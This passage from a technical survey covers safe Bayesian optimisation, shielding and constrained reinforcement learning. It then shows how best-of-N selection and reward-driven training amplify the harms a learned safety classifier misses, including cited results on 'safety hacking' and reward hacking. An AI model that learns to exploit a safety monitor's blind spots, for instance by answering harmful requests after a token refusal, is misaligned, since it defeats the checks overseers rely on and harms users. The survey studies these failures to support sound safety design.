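| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With B = 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, the rate of unsafe runs averaged below 1% across functions. But the theorem's 1% limit is for each function, and the worst function had a rate of 13.4%. A designer who tested this setting on a typical benchmark could easily conclude that it was safe.

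Choosing a very large B isn't a good solution either. Even with the correct B, almost a third of runs did not start exploring, and doubling B raised this to more than two-thirds. A designer also doesn't know what counts as a large B for an unfamiliar function.

The kernel can also be wrong. In another test, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt with a kernel whose length scale was four times too long, so the model underestimated how quickly f changes. On the worst function, 943 of 10,000 runs included an unsafe trial.

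### Replacing the norm with a limit on slope

LoSBO, the last algorithm in the table, is the alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose. It keeps the Gaussian process for choosing which setting to try but doesn't use it to decide what is safe. That decision requires only a limit L on the slope of f and a limit E on the error of any reading. After a reading y at setting x, LoSBO adds to the safe set every setting x′ with

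y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The true value at x is at least y − E, and f can fall by at most L·d(x, x′) between x and x′, so f(x′) ≥ h. If the limits E and L are both correct, every trial is safe with certainty, not just with high probability.

Suppose the office agent completes a share x of its tasks without asking for confirmation, and at most 5% of all tasks may involve harm. At x = 0.2, reviewers measure a harm rate of 2%, with an error of at most 1 percentage point. If the harm rate rises with a slope of at most 10 points per unit of x, LoSBO can move by (5 − 2 − 1)/10 = 0.2 and allow settings up to x = 0.4. If the true limit on the slope is 30 points, the harm rate at x = 0.4 could be 9%.

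Unlike SafeOpt's theorem, this proof doesn't require errors to average to zero. If reviewers miss a fifth of harmful tasks, they understate any harm rate up to 5% by at most 1 percentage point. Adding that point to E restores the guarantee, although LoSBO can then move only to x = 0.3. Like a tighter budget, this correction fails when f is a yes-or-no label on one action, because a single miss raises E to 1 and LoSBO can't certify anything new. When a harm rate is measured on a sample of tasks, any useful error limit holds only with high probability, so the guarantee does too.

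In their experiments, Fiedler and colleagues computed the slope limit from the true function, which is not available in real applications, and added 10%. They did this for both LoSBO and SafeOpt. They argue that engineers can often derive such a limit from physics or a detailed simulation. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that the slope and noise limits are unknown too, and that estimating the slope is about as hard as estimating the norm. For a motor, a slope limit has a physical meaning that the norm lacks, but neither the slope limit nor the norm can be derived from physics for human judgements of harm.

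LoSBO also lacks a proof that it will find a good setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it can fail to explore on some unusual functions, though they did not see this in their experiments.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm but try to learn an upper bound on it. In each round, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings so far and calculates their norms. It discards the largest norms, up to about 78 with their settings, and uses the largest remaining one as B. A neural network also predicts the norm, but its prediction can only make the algorithm more cautious.

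The theorem guarantees, with 99% confidence, that B is at least the true norm with a probability of at least 90%. With δ = 0.01, all trials are then safe with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%. This is weaker than the 99% that SafeOpt guarantees when the designer knows the norm.

The theorem also replaces the known bound with another assumption, that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to having a "sampling oracle", since nobody knows which distribution the true function comes from. In a test on 200 functions, B was too low in only two cases. But these functions were themselves random combinations of kernel functions, so the test doesn't cover a cost that is flat almost everywhere and rises steeply in one place.

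Such steep rises are common at the edge of safety. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a at every step, so that it shrinks toward zero when a = 0.9999 and grows without limit when a = 1.0001. They therefore estimate separate norms for small regions around the settings already tried, so the algorithm doesn't have to account for steep changes in distant, unsafe regions. The difficulty remains if the steep change begins inside one of these small regions and no reading has revealed it.

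In an experiment on a function with a norm of 5, the new algorithm found the best setting safely. SafeOpt failed to find it in the available trials with B = 25, and ran unsafe trials with B = 1. The new algorithm also adjusted trained policies on six simulated control tasks without a violation, and tuned the controller of a real pendulum in 30 trials, all safe.

### Accepting a controlled rate of violations

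*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) makes no assumption about the shape of the safety function, but it allows a chosen fraction α of trials to be unsafe. Its method, SAFE-BOCP, sets SafeOpt's β using online conformal prediction, which adjusts the width of a model's uncertainty intervals in response to the model's past errors.

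The algorithm keeps a running score Δ, which it updates after every trial:

Δ ← Δ + η(err − α′).

Here err is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η sets the size of the adjustment, and α′ is an internal target slightly below α. A higher score means a larger β. When Δ reaches 1, β becomes infinite, and the algorithm tries only the settings the designer knew to be safe at the start.

For 100 trials with α = 10%, η = 2 and an initial score of 0, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives α′ = 8.6%. An unsafe first trial raises the score to 1.83, and each safe trial lowers it by 0.17, so the algorithm has to run five trials at its starting settings before it can explore again. These pauses in exploration ensure that at most ten of the 100 trials are unsafe, however badly the Gaussian process fits.

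Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for any α above zero, but the proof requires α′ to be positive. With these settings, the allowance must therefore be at least 1.5 violations over the whole run, or α = 1.5% for 100 trials. The method can't come arbitrarily close to zero violations in a short run. Doing so would require some assumption about f, because any trial outside the starting set might be unsafe.

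The algorithm also needs to know after each trial whether that trial was safe. If reviewers miss a fifth of unsafe trials, ten recorded violations correspond to about 12.5 true ones. A second version of the algorithm allows noisy readings if the designer can limit the probability of large errors. It counts a trial as unsafe unless the reading clears the threshold by a margin. For 25 trials and 90% reliability, readings can overstate safety by that margin at most 0.42% of the time. If the noise is normally distributed, this requires a margin of about 2.6 standard deviations.

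That version works for readings on a continuous scale but not for unreliable yes-or-no labels. If reviewers may miss more than 0.42% of unsafe trials, the required margin is larger than the difference between "safe" and "unsafe". The algorithm then counts every trial as unsafe and, after the first trial, never leaves its starting settings.

In a simulation of 50 trials with a poorly chosen kernel and a 30% limit on unsafe trials, SAFE-BOCP stayed within the limit throughout and reached 97.5% of the best possible value by trial 20. SafeOpt reached 94.5% by trial 25, when its violation rate was above 30%.

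Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on human judgements. The algorithms recommended films to ten people in a public ratings dataset, and a recommendation counted as unsafe if the person had rated the film below 4 out of 5. Nobody could calculate the norm of a person's taste, so the experimenters set B = 3. SafeOpt, which aims for no violations, recommended some films with low ratings, while SAFE-BOCP kept the share of low ratings within the chosen limits. Films are an easy case because a person's rating is the true cost, whereas a reviewer who judges whether a file is confidential can be wrong.

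### Falling back on a safe policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, an algorithm that intervenes during an episode, whereas the methods so far choose a setting and run a whole trial with it. SOOPER starts with a cautious policy, called a policy prior, from a simulator or old data. A second policy learns to earn more reward, and SOOPER switches to the cautious one whenever continuing would risk exceeding the budget.

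At step t, it adds the cost incurred so far to a pessimistic estimate of future cost, assuming that the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. The learned policy may act only if

(cost so far) + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d,

where Q(s, a) is the pessimistic estimate. With a budget of 5 and a cost of 2 so far, an action with a discounted estimate of 2.5 can go ahead, but an estimate of 3.5 triggers the switch. The learned policy trains in a model of the environment where an episode ends at the switch, with the reward that the cautious policy would be expected to earn from there. This encourages it to find behaviour that is better than the cautious policy and doesn't trigger the switch.

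The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. Although the method checks every step, the guarantee limits only expected cost, and Wendl and colleagues leave constraints on particular states to future work. The guarantee requires a cautious policy that is actually safe and known limits on how fast the dynamics, reward and cost change. It also still requires a known norm bound for the dynamics, which Fiedler and colleagues found impossible to supply.

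The theoretical safety margin is also very large. It adds to the cost of each step the model's uncertainty multiplied by

C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n)β/σ,

where n is the number of state variables, σ is the size of the noise in the dynamics, and C is the larger of the maximum cost and a bound on the kernel. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, the multiplier is about 5,900. An uncertainty of only 0.00001 at every step would then add 5.9 to the total, more than a budget of 5.

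In practice, Wendl and colleagues estimate uncertainty from how much several neural networks disagree. SOOPER stayed within its budget on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the cautious policy was trained on. It also learned to drive a real remote-controlled car around obstacles, roughly doubling the cautious policy's reward while meeting the constraint throughout learning. In simulation, Wendl and colleagues generally averaged cost over 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the budget.

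The main proof assumes known costs, but an appendix extends it to learned ones. It replaces the cost with

μ_c(s, a) + βσ_c(s, a),

where μ_c is the cost model's prediction and σ_c its uncertainty. For this to work, the true cost must belong to the kernel's function space, with a bounded norm, and the model must be calibrated, meaning that its error never exceeds βσ_c for any state and action. The extension thus requires realizability and a uniform error limit, though one that can be wide where data are scarce and narrow where they are plentiful.

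Disagreement between networks doesn't establish this kind of calibration. If the training labels treat harmful calendar invitations as harmless, networks trained on those labels will tend to agree that the invitations are harmless, so the estimated uncertainty will be small where the cost is wrong. A running total based on the classifier's scores also omits any harm the classifier misses. And if the designer used those scores to select the cautious policy, falling back on it may not be safe.

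### How a shield works

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses explicit rules instead of costs. The rules can refer to time, such as "once a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". For the office agent, a rule might be that no confidential file leaves the firm before its owner approves. Before training begins, software computes the shield from the rules and a simplified model of the environment. At each step, the shield either gives the agent a list of allowed actions or replaces an unsafe action the agent has chosen.

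It isn't enough to block actions that break a rule immediately. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. Their shield treats the problem as a game against the environment, and the standard way to solve such a game is as follows:

1. Mark every state that breaks a rule.
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
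3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no new states.
4. In each unmarked state, allow only the actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

For example, suppose the agent can schedule an email but can't cancel it. A state in which a confidential file is attached to a scheduled email doesn't break the rule yet, but every action from there leads to a leak. Step 2 marks that state, and step 4 blocks the agent from scheduling the email.

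Every unmarked state has at least one allowed action, because step 2 would otherwise have marked it. An agent that starts in an unmarked state and takes only allowed actions therefore never reaches a marked one. This holds from the first step of training, whatever the learning algorithm does. The model doesn't need exact probabilities and can be much simpler than the real environment, but it must include everything the environment might do. If the email system sometimes sends drafts by mistake and the model leaves this out, the proof doesn't apply.

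The proof also depends on how the shield recognises states. Alshiekh and colleagues use a function that assigns a label to each real state, and the shield checks only these labels. If a classifier supplies them and labels a confidential file "ordinary", the shield detects no violation when the agent sends the file. The proof still holds for the labels, but it does not rule out the leak.

### The effect of rare misses

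A small error rate in the labels can undo the promise of safety at every step. Suppose a shield wrongly allows one unsafe action in 1,000, and the agent proposes 200 unsafe actions per episode. If the misses are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

Reducing this to 1% per episode would require a miss rate of about one in 20,000.

If the misses aren't independent, anywhere from 0.1% to 20% of episodes could contain a miss at the same average miss rate. The share is 0.1% if the misses all fall in the same episodes, for instance because the classifier fails completely on one rare kind of file, and 20% if no episode contains more than one miss. A firm that knows only the average miss rate should plan for 20%.

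Even this limit assumes that the miss rate and the number of unsafe proposals stay the same during training. A policy can learn to prefer the unsafe actions that the shield lets through if they earn more reward.

### Shields with learned parts

Several newer designs replace some of the knowledge that a logical shield needs with estimates from data. Some handle imperfect perception, where the agent infers its state from images or text. Others learn how the environment behaves, and ProSh, a shield for constrained reinforcement learning, uses a learned cost critic.

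| Shield | Learned part | Still assumed | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | A set of states the agent might be in | The environment model, the list of unsafe states, and correctly labelled examples that resemble those met in use | The set contains the true state with a chosen probability at each step |
| Interval POMDP | Ranges for the error rates of perception | The environment model, the list of unsafe states, and ranges that contain the true rates | A limit on the probability of harm that holds for every error rate in the ranges |
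| Robust | Ranges for the probabilities of next states | Correct recognition of unsafe states, and ranges that contain the true probabilities | A limit on the probability of harm that holds for every model in the ranges |
| ProSh | A critic that predicts future cost | A limit on the critic's error | A limit on expected cost, which loosens as the critic's error grows |

A conformal shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the prediction set. If the classifier can't distinguish an ordinary file from a confidential one, the set contains both possibilities, and the agent has to ask before sending. With 99% coverage at each step, the chance that the set omits the true state at least once in a 20-step task can be as high as 20%. The 99% is also an average over all situations. If 2% of situations involve confidential files, the set could omit the true state in half of those and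 still have 99% coverage overall.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a model in which the agent sees only imperfect signs of its state. The interval version allows for uncertainty about how often those signs are wrong. Suppose 2% of files are confidential. The scanner reports "ordinary" for between 5% and 15% of confidential files, and for between 90% and 98% of ordinary ones. After a report of "ordinary", the probability that the file is confidential is at most

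(0.02 × 0.15) / (0.02 × 0.15 + 0.98 × 0.90) ≈ 0.34%.

With a limit of 0.3%, the shield would stop the agent from sending the file, although the midpoints of the ranges give a probability of only 0.22%.

In the usual POMDP, each report depends only on the current state, with new random errors each time. Under this assumption, a second "ordinary" report lowers the worst-case probability from 0.34% to about 0.06%, and the shield would allow the agent to send the file. But a classifier that misreads a file once will probably misread it again. If the second scan always repeats the first, the worst case is still 0.34%. Using wider ranges for the error rates doesn't correct the mistake of treating the errors as independent.

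A robust shield for learned dynamics can't keep the logical guarantee, because no finite amount of data can show that a transition is impossible. If an action never led to an unsafe state in 1,000 independent trials, we can be 99% confident that the probability of it doing so is at most about 0.46%. Using the action 20 times could then have an 8.8% chance of leading to an unsafe state at least once. This calculation also assumes that the classifier recognized every unsafe outcome in those trials. If it misses every outcome of one kind, the count stays at zero however often that kind occurs.

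ProSh doesn't need a model of the environment because its shield relies on the critic's predictions. The earlier rule for mixing a new policy with a known safe baseline shows the effect of a wrong prediction. With a budget of 0.05 and a baseline cost of 0.01, a policy with an estimated cost of 0.21 could run a fifth of the time. If that policy's true expected cost is 0.31, the mixture's expected cost is 0.07, which is over the budget.

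Even a perfect critic can't correct a wrong cost signal. If the signal comes from a classifier that misses half of all harm, the same mixture has a true expected cost of 0.10, twice the budget.

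## How optimisation finds the violations a safety model misses

A safety model that misses little harm on ordinary outputs can let through much more once an optimiser chooses among the outputs it accepts. This can happen without any training. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) study a common setup in which a system samples N answers to a prompt from a language model, drops those that a safety model rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest learned reward, or nothing if no answers remain.

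Safety hacking occurs when the returned answer passes the safety model but is unsafe. It has two causes. Contamination is the presence of unsafe answers among the accepted ones. Amplification occurs when the reward ranking favours those unsafe answers, so that the system returns them more often than a random choice among accepted answers would. Suppose an office agent drafts 100 replies to a client, and the classifier misses drafts that quote a confidential file. If quotations make a draft look thorough, the reward model may rank such a draft first. The agent would then return it even if it were the only one of the 100 that quoted the file.

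### A rare miss among many samples

In the simplest case, a prompt has only two possible answers and the safety model accepts both. The language model gives the unsafe answer with probability ε and the safe one otherwise, and the reward model scores the unsafe answer higher. The system then returns the unsafe answer whenever it appears at least once among the N samples. All N samples are safe with probability (1 − ε)^N, so

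P(unsafe answer returned) = 1 − (1 − ε)^N.

With ε = 0.1%, this probability is 0.1% for one sample, 63% for 1,000 samples and 99% for about 4,600.

Both learned models can have tiny average errors in this example. Suppose the safety model scores answers from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), accepts those scoring at least b, and gives the unsafe answer exactly b. Its root-mean-square error is b√ε, or about 0.03 when b = 0.95. The reward model's error is ξ√ε if it overrates the unsafe answer by ξ. Both errors vanish as ε goes to zero, but drawing a number of samples proportional to 1/ε still makes an unsafe result very likely.

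The effect reverses if the reward model scores the safe answer higher. The system then returns the unsafe answer only when all N samples are unsafe, which happens with probability ε^N, so more sampling reduces harm.

### High scores among safe and unsafe answers

With many possible answers, the result depends on how often safe and unsafe answers get very high scores. For a score threshold t, let p_safe be the probability that one sampled answer is safe, passes the safety model and scores above t. Let p_unsafe be the corresponding probability for unsafe answers. If at least one unsafe accepted answer scores above t and no safe accepted answer does, the system returns an unsafe answer. Therefore

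P(unsafe answer returned) ≥ (1 − p_safe)^N − (1 − p_safe − p_unsafe)^N.

The first term is the probability that no safe accepted answer scores above t. Subtracting the second term removes the cases where no unsafe accepted answer does either. Exchanging the roles of safe and unsafe answers gives an upper bound:

P(unsafe answer returned) ≤ 1 − (1 − p_unsafe)^N + (1 − p_safe − p_unsafe)^N.

Both bounds hold for every threshold, so one can choose the threshold that makes each bound tightest. If p_safe is zero and p_unsafe is 1%, for example, the lower bound is 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500.

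Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe result tends to 1 if, for some sequence of thresholds, N × p_safe goes to zero while N × p_unsafe grows without limit. This condition holds, for instance, when true rewards are bounded and the reward model's errors are normally distributed, with a larger standard deviation on unsafe accepted answers than on safe ones. If the condition holds for only 10% of prompts, the overall rate of unsafe results still ends up at 10% or more.

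In their toy problem, 39% of sampled answers are safe and accepted, 1% are unsafe and accepted, and the safety model correctly rejects the rest. Safe accepted answers have a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model adds normal error with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for unsafe ones. At N = 1, the returned answer was unsafe 2.3% of the time, close to the 2.5% of accepted answers that are unsafe. At N = 8,192, it was unsafe 99.96% of the time, and the average true reward fell from about 0.79 to 0.20. With t = 1.75, the lower bound on the probability of returning an unsafe answer at N = 8,192 is about 99%.

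Sampling many answers did not by itself raise the unsafe rate. When the errors on unsafe answers also had a standard deviation of 0.2, the unsafe rate fell to zero by N = 32. When those errors had a standard deviation of 0.6, the unsafe rate reached 70% at N = 8,192.

### A test with language models

Wachi and colleagues then sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, for each of 714 test prompts from three collections of harmful requests. They filtered the answers with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, and used a HarmBench classifier to judge which were truly unsafe. They ranked the same accepted answers with two reward models, Beaver from the Safe RLHF project and the newer Skywork, and repeated the Beaver test with another filter, ShieldGemma.

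The last two columns of the table split the unsafe rate at N = 256 into cases where every accepted answer was unsafe and cases where an unsafe answer outranked a safe one.

| Filter | Reward model | Unsafe, N = 1 | Unsafe, N = 256 | No safe answer available | Unsafe answer outranked a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
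| ShieldGemma | Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

The first two rows use the same answers, filter decisions and HarmBench labels, so the reversal comes entirely from the ranking. So whether more sampling will raise or lower harm can't be predicted from a filter's error rate. The Skywork result doesn't establish that larger searches are safe, because the test stopped at 256 answers and the theorem concerns extreme scores that only larger samples reach.

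These rates leave out prompts for which no answer passed the filter. With ShieldGemma, those made up 14% of prompts at N = 1 but only 1% at N = 256. As a share of all prompts, unsafe results therefore rose more than the table shows, from about 10.4% to 14.6%.

The HarmBench judge is also a classifier, and ranking can amplify its errors. Suppose 3% of accepted answers are unsafe, and the judge detects 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It then flags about 7.6% of accepted answers, and almost two-thirds of the flagged answers are harmless. A reward model that favours these wrongly flagged answers would appear to cause safety hacking. Harm that both the filter and the judge miss wouldn't appear in the results.

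*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) found both problems with other combinations of classifiers. On a test set with human labels, the commercial safety judge Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of those 30, when about three would be expected if the two classifiers' errors were independent. In a separate audit of answers that Jev confidently passed but another classifier flagged, people judged only 13% harmful. The comparison between Beaver and Skywork is therefore more informative than the exact rates, though it still assumes that the judge's errors don't favour one reward model.

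### Staying close to the filtered answers

A designer can limit amplification by keeping the final policy close to the filtered reference, which is the language model's own distribution of answers after the filter removes the rejected ones. Let u be the unsafe share of the filtered reference, and let w be an answer's probability under the final policy divided by its probability under the filtered reference. Over the filtered reference, w has mean 1 and w² has mean C, the coverage coefficient. The variance of w is therefore C − 1, which is also called the χ² divergence.

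Let I be 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. The policy's unsafe rate is the average of wI over the filtered reference, so

P(unsafe) − u = E[(w − 1)(I − u)].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which also gave the general change-of-measure bound, then yields

|P(unsafe) − u| ≤ √((C − 1) u (1 − u)).

The number of samples does not appear in this bound. With u = 1% and C = 2, the unsafe rate is at most 10.9%. A policy reaches that limit if it multiplies the probability of every unsafe answer by the same factor above 1 and that of every safe answer by the same factor below 1, so C and u alone can't give a tighter bound.

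The bound on the unsafe rate is low only when there is little optimisation. When u = 1%, it guarantees an unsafe rate of at most 2% only if C is at most about 1.01. By the same inequality, the average learned reward can then rise by no more than about a tenth of its standard deviation. Picking the best of N accepted answers makes C much larger. If no scores are tied, C is N²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2. With the toy problem's contamination of 2.5%, the bound no longer rules out an unsafe rate of 100% once N reaches about 80.

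Wachi and colleagues propose a method that keeps C small, called constrained pessimistic sampling, or cPes. Despite the name, it doesn't use a pessimistic cost estimate. It clips the learned reward to a range of width R and then draws an accepted answer at random with weight

w = max(0, (clipped reward − z) / β),

where the cut-off z makes the weights average 1. A larger β makes the weights more equal, and C never exceeds 1 + R/β.

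In the toy problem, R = 4 and β = 1, so C is at most 5 and the χ² bound on the unsafe rate is about 34%. Their proof also shows that w never exceeds 5, which gives a tighter limit of 5 × 2.5% = 12.5%. The actual rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% however many answers they sampled. Reducing β to 0.02 allowed much stronger selection, and the rate at N = 8,192 rose to 15%.

Limiting C does not remove contamination. At C = 1 the policy is a random choice among accepted answers, and its unsafe rate is exactly u. Only a better filter reduces u. If e is the root-mean-square error of the safety score and q is the share of answers that pass, then

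u ≤ e² / (b²q),

because every missed answer has an error of at least b. With e = 0.1, b = 0.95 and q = 80%, u is at most 1.4%.

Staying close to the reference can also make results less safe than plain selection, because the bound limits how far the unsafe rate can fall as well as how far it can rise. Skywork tends to rank safe answers higher, so stronger selection with it reduces harm. At N = 256, plain selection with Skywork returned an unsafe answer 6.8% of the time, compared with 8.7% for cPes.

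Some systems penalise learned cost instead of filtering on it. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) rank answers by r − λĉ. They use a small set of prompts to choose λ so that the best policy under a KL penalty has an expected learned cost within the budget. Their guarantee covers only the learned cost. If the cost model gives both answers in the two-answer example the same cost, the cost penalty lowers both scores equally, and the system returns the unsafe answer exactly as often as it would without that penalty, whatever the value of λ.

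### From selection to constrained training

Wachi and colleagues' best-of-N theorems assume independent samples from a fixed model, so they don't cover training or searches that refine an answer in response to its score. Choosing among N accepted answers can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was in the filtered reference, whereas training can keep raising an answer's probability unless a penalty stops it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the KL divergence from a reference policy as the most popular such penalty in 2026.

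A small calculation shows how a KL penalty, a budget and a missed violation interact. Suppose the office agent's reference policy acts harmlessly in 94% of tasks, does harm that the classifier detects in 5%, and does harm that it misses in 1%. Both kinds of harm earn one extra unit of reward. Training maximises reward minus η times the KL divergence from the reference policy, with a budget of 5% for measured harm. As in the algorithm of Latham and Moharrami, the best policy reweights each kind of behaviour by exp((r − λĉ)/η), where r is the reward, ĉ is the measured cost, and λ is set so that measured harm meets the budget.

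| Policy | Measured harm | Missed harm | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 5% | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Trained, η = 1 | 5% | 2.7% | 7.7% |
| Trained, η = 0.5 | 5% | 6.9% | 11.9% |
| Trained, η = 0.2 | 5% | 58.2% | 63.2% |
| Trained, η = 0.1 | 5% | 94.6% | 99.6% |

Every trained policy satisfies the measured constraint, and its multiplier has converged. A weaker KL penalty lets the policy collect more of the extra reward, but the budget allows this only through harm that the classifier misses. As with selection, the outcome depends on whether the reward favours the missed violations. If missed harm earned no extra reward, its share would stay at 1% for every η.

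### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

Researchers first studied this problem in learned rewards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) reported that training a model, or selecting its answers, to maximise a learned reward can raise that reward while an independent measure of quality first improves and then declines. The decline isn't inevitable. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a reward model that adds the same error to every answer still ranks all answers correctly, so selecting by its scores can't reduce expected true reward.

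*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that a KL penalty may fail badly when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose that, under the reference policy, the probability of an error larger than s is 1/s³. An error above a million then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. If training raises this probability to 0.1%, the average error rises by at least 1,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.03. C is about 10¹², so even a very loose limit on C would exclude the new policy. The paper also proves that optimisation under a KL penalty improves true quality when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality.

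For a cost constraint, the relevant error is c\* − ĉ. A classifier's score lies between 0 and 1, but true harm may be unbounded, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* reports that most true cost distributions in safe reinforcement learning are heavy-tailed. A KL limit can then allow expected true cost to rise very far while measured cost hardly changes. This extreme case can't occur if the true cost only records whether an answer is safe, but the table above shows how much harm a KL penalty can still permit.

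χ² penalties react more strongly to large increases in probability. Suppose 2.5% of accepted answers are unsafe, all of them have a learned reward of 4, and all safe answers have a reward of 0. With a penalty weight of 1, the best policy under a KL penalty returns an unsafe answer 58% of the time, compared with 12% for cPes. The comparison is fair for small changes, where the two penalties are nearly equal. For large changes, the KL penalty lets an answer's weight grow exponentially with its reward, while under cPes the weight grows only linearly.

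*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits how much the average score can rise, if the probability of a score above t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ, up to scaling. This covers ln C, which is the Rényi divergence of order 2. The theorem also applies to the error c\* − ĉ if it has such a tail under the reference policy.

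To test the idea, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on learned rewards raised to high powers, which kept the ranking of answers but produced extreme scores. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model first rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off. The reward tails were artificial, however, and the stronger model used to measure true quality was itself learned. The penalty weight was also 1 at every order. Since Rényi divergence never decreases with its order, the higher-order runs had a stronger penalty for the same change in policy, which may explain some of their stability.

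The strength of the KL penalty doesn't determine the outcome by itself either. Training can also periodically reset the reference policy to the current policy. In theory, k stages separated by resets lead to the same final policy as one stage with the KL weight divided by k, because each stage multiplies the probabilities by the same exponential factor. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) found that the two approaches reached similar learned rewards in practice, but training with resets gave a significantly higher true reward. Bounds that depend only on the final distance from the reference can't explain this difference.

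### Training against a learned safety model

Lee and colleagues measured how the harm a safety model misses changes when that model supplies the training signal. They trained two language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For harmful prompts, the usual reward was one minus the probability of harm estimated by the safety model, Jev. They then counted answers that Jev confidently passed but a second classifier, Qwen3Guard, labelled unsafe.

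Such answers became less common in all 11 runs with this reward, and the decrease was statistically significant in seven. In the main run on Llama 3.1, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful prompts. But they tended to make up a growing share of the remaining harm, because training was faster at removing the harm that Jev detected than the harm it missed.

A yes-or-no reward had the opposite effect. When Lee and colleagues gave the same reward to every answer with an estimated harm probability below 50%, missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. Attack success on HarmBench still fell from 28.7% to about 16%, so that benchmark alone would have indicated an improvement. With WildGuard as the safety model and a probability reward, missed harm doubled in one of two runs according to one reference classifier's labels, but Qwen3Guard's labels showed no clear change.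 Most of the answers behind the increase began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for.

The human audit leaves the size of these changes uncertain. It found only 13% of flagged passes harmful, but it used answers from two of the probability-reward runs, and the two annotators often disagreed. No one audited the runs with yes-or-no rewards or WildGuard. The training also had no cost budget, and on harmful prompts no separate reward for helpfulness competed with safety. In the office calculation, missed harm grows because it earns extra reward, an incentive these runs largely lacked.

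Evidence from constrained training itself is thin. The navigation tests from *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, described earlier, did constrain a learned cost, and the Safe RLHF-style policies exceeded their true budgets. A comparison with policies trained on the true cost helps to separate the effect of the cost model from that of the training algorithm:

| Task | True budget | Trained on true cost | Trained on learned cost |
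|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 |

Most of the excess therefore comes from learning the cost. True cost settled at a steady level in these runs, as expected when a multiplier holds measured cost at its limit. The experiment didn't vary how strongly the policy could optimise, so it can't show whether stronger optimisation would have made the violations worse.

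*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) tests a training method that removes recorded actions a learned constraint marks as unsafe, then trains the policy to favour the most rewarding of the rest. On five simulated tasks, a better learned constraint reduced true violations by 35% to 97% compared with an earlier method. Leaving fewer unsafe actions in the training data can therefore greatly reduce violations, but these results don't measure how much the preference for reward amplified the unsafe actions that remained.

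A designer can also search for missed violations before a deployed policy exploits them. Dann and colleagues prove that finding the policy that best exploits a learned simulator's errors is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem where the reward is the size of the error at each step. They alternate between training such a policy and improving the simulator in the regions it visits, which reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered most. For a cost model, the designer would train a policy to find actions where c\* exceeds ĉ, which requires trusted labels on the actions it tries. If every available judge made the same mistake as the cost model, the labels would not reveal the error and the search would miss it.

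## Guarantees from held-out tests on trusted labels

Most of the guarantees so far rest on assumptions about training, such as a small cost error, good coverage or a realizable model. A designer can avoid these assumptions by testing the finished policy. The firm trains its office agent by any method, freezes it, runs it on fresh tasks, and has careful reviewers label what it does. It deploys the agent only if an upper confidence bound on the true rate of harm is within the budget. The test is still valid if the cost model is poor, though the agent is then less likely to pass.

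Thomas et al. (2019) built a general framework around this idea, called Seldonian algorithms. The designer's goal is an algorithm that satisfies

P(g(policy) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

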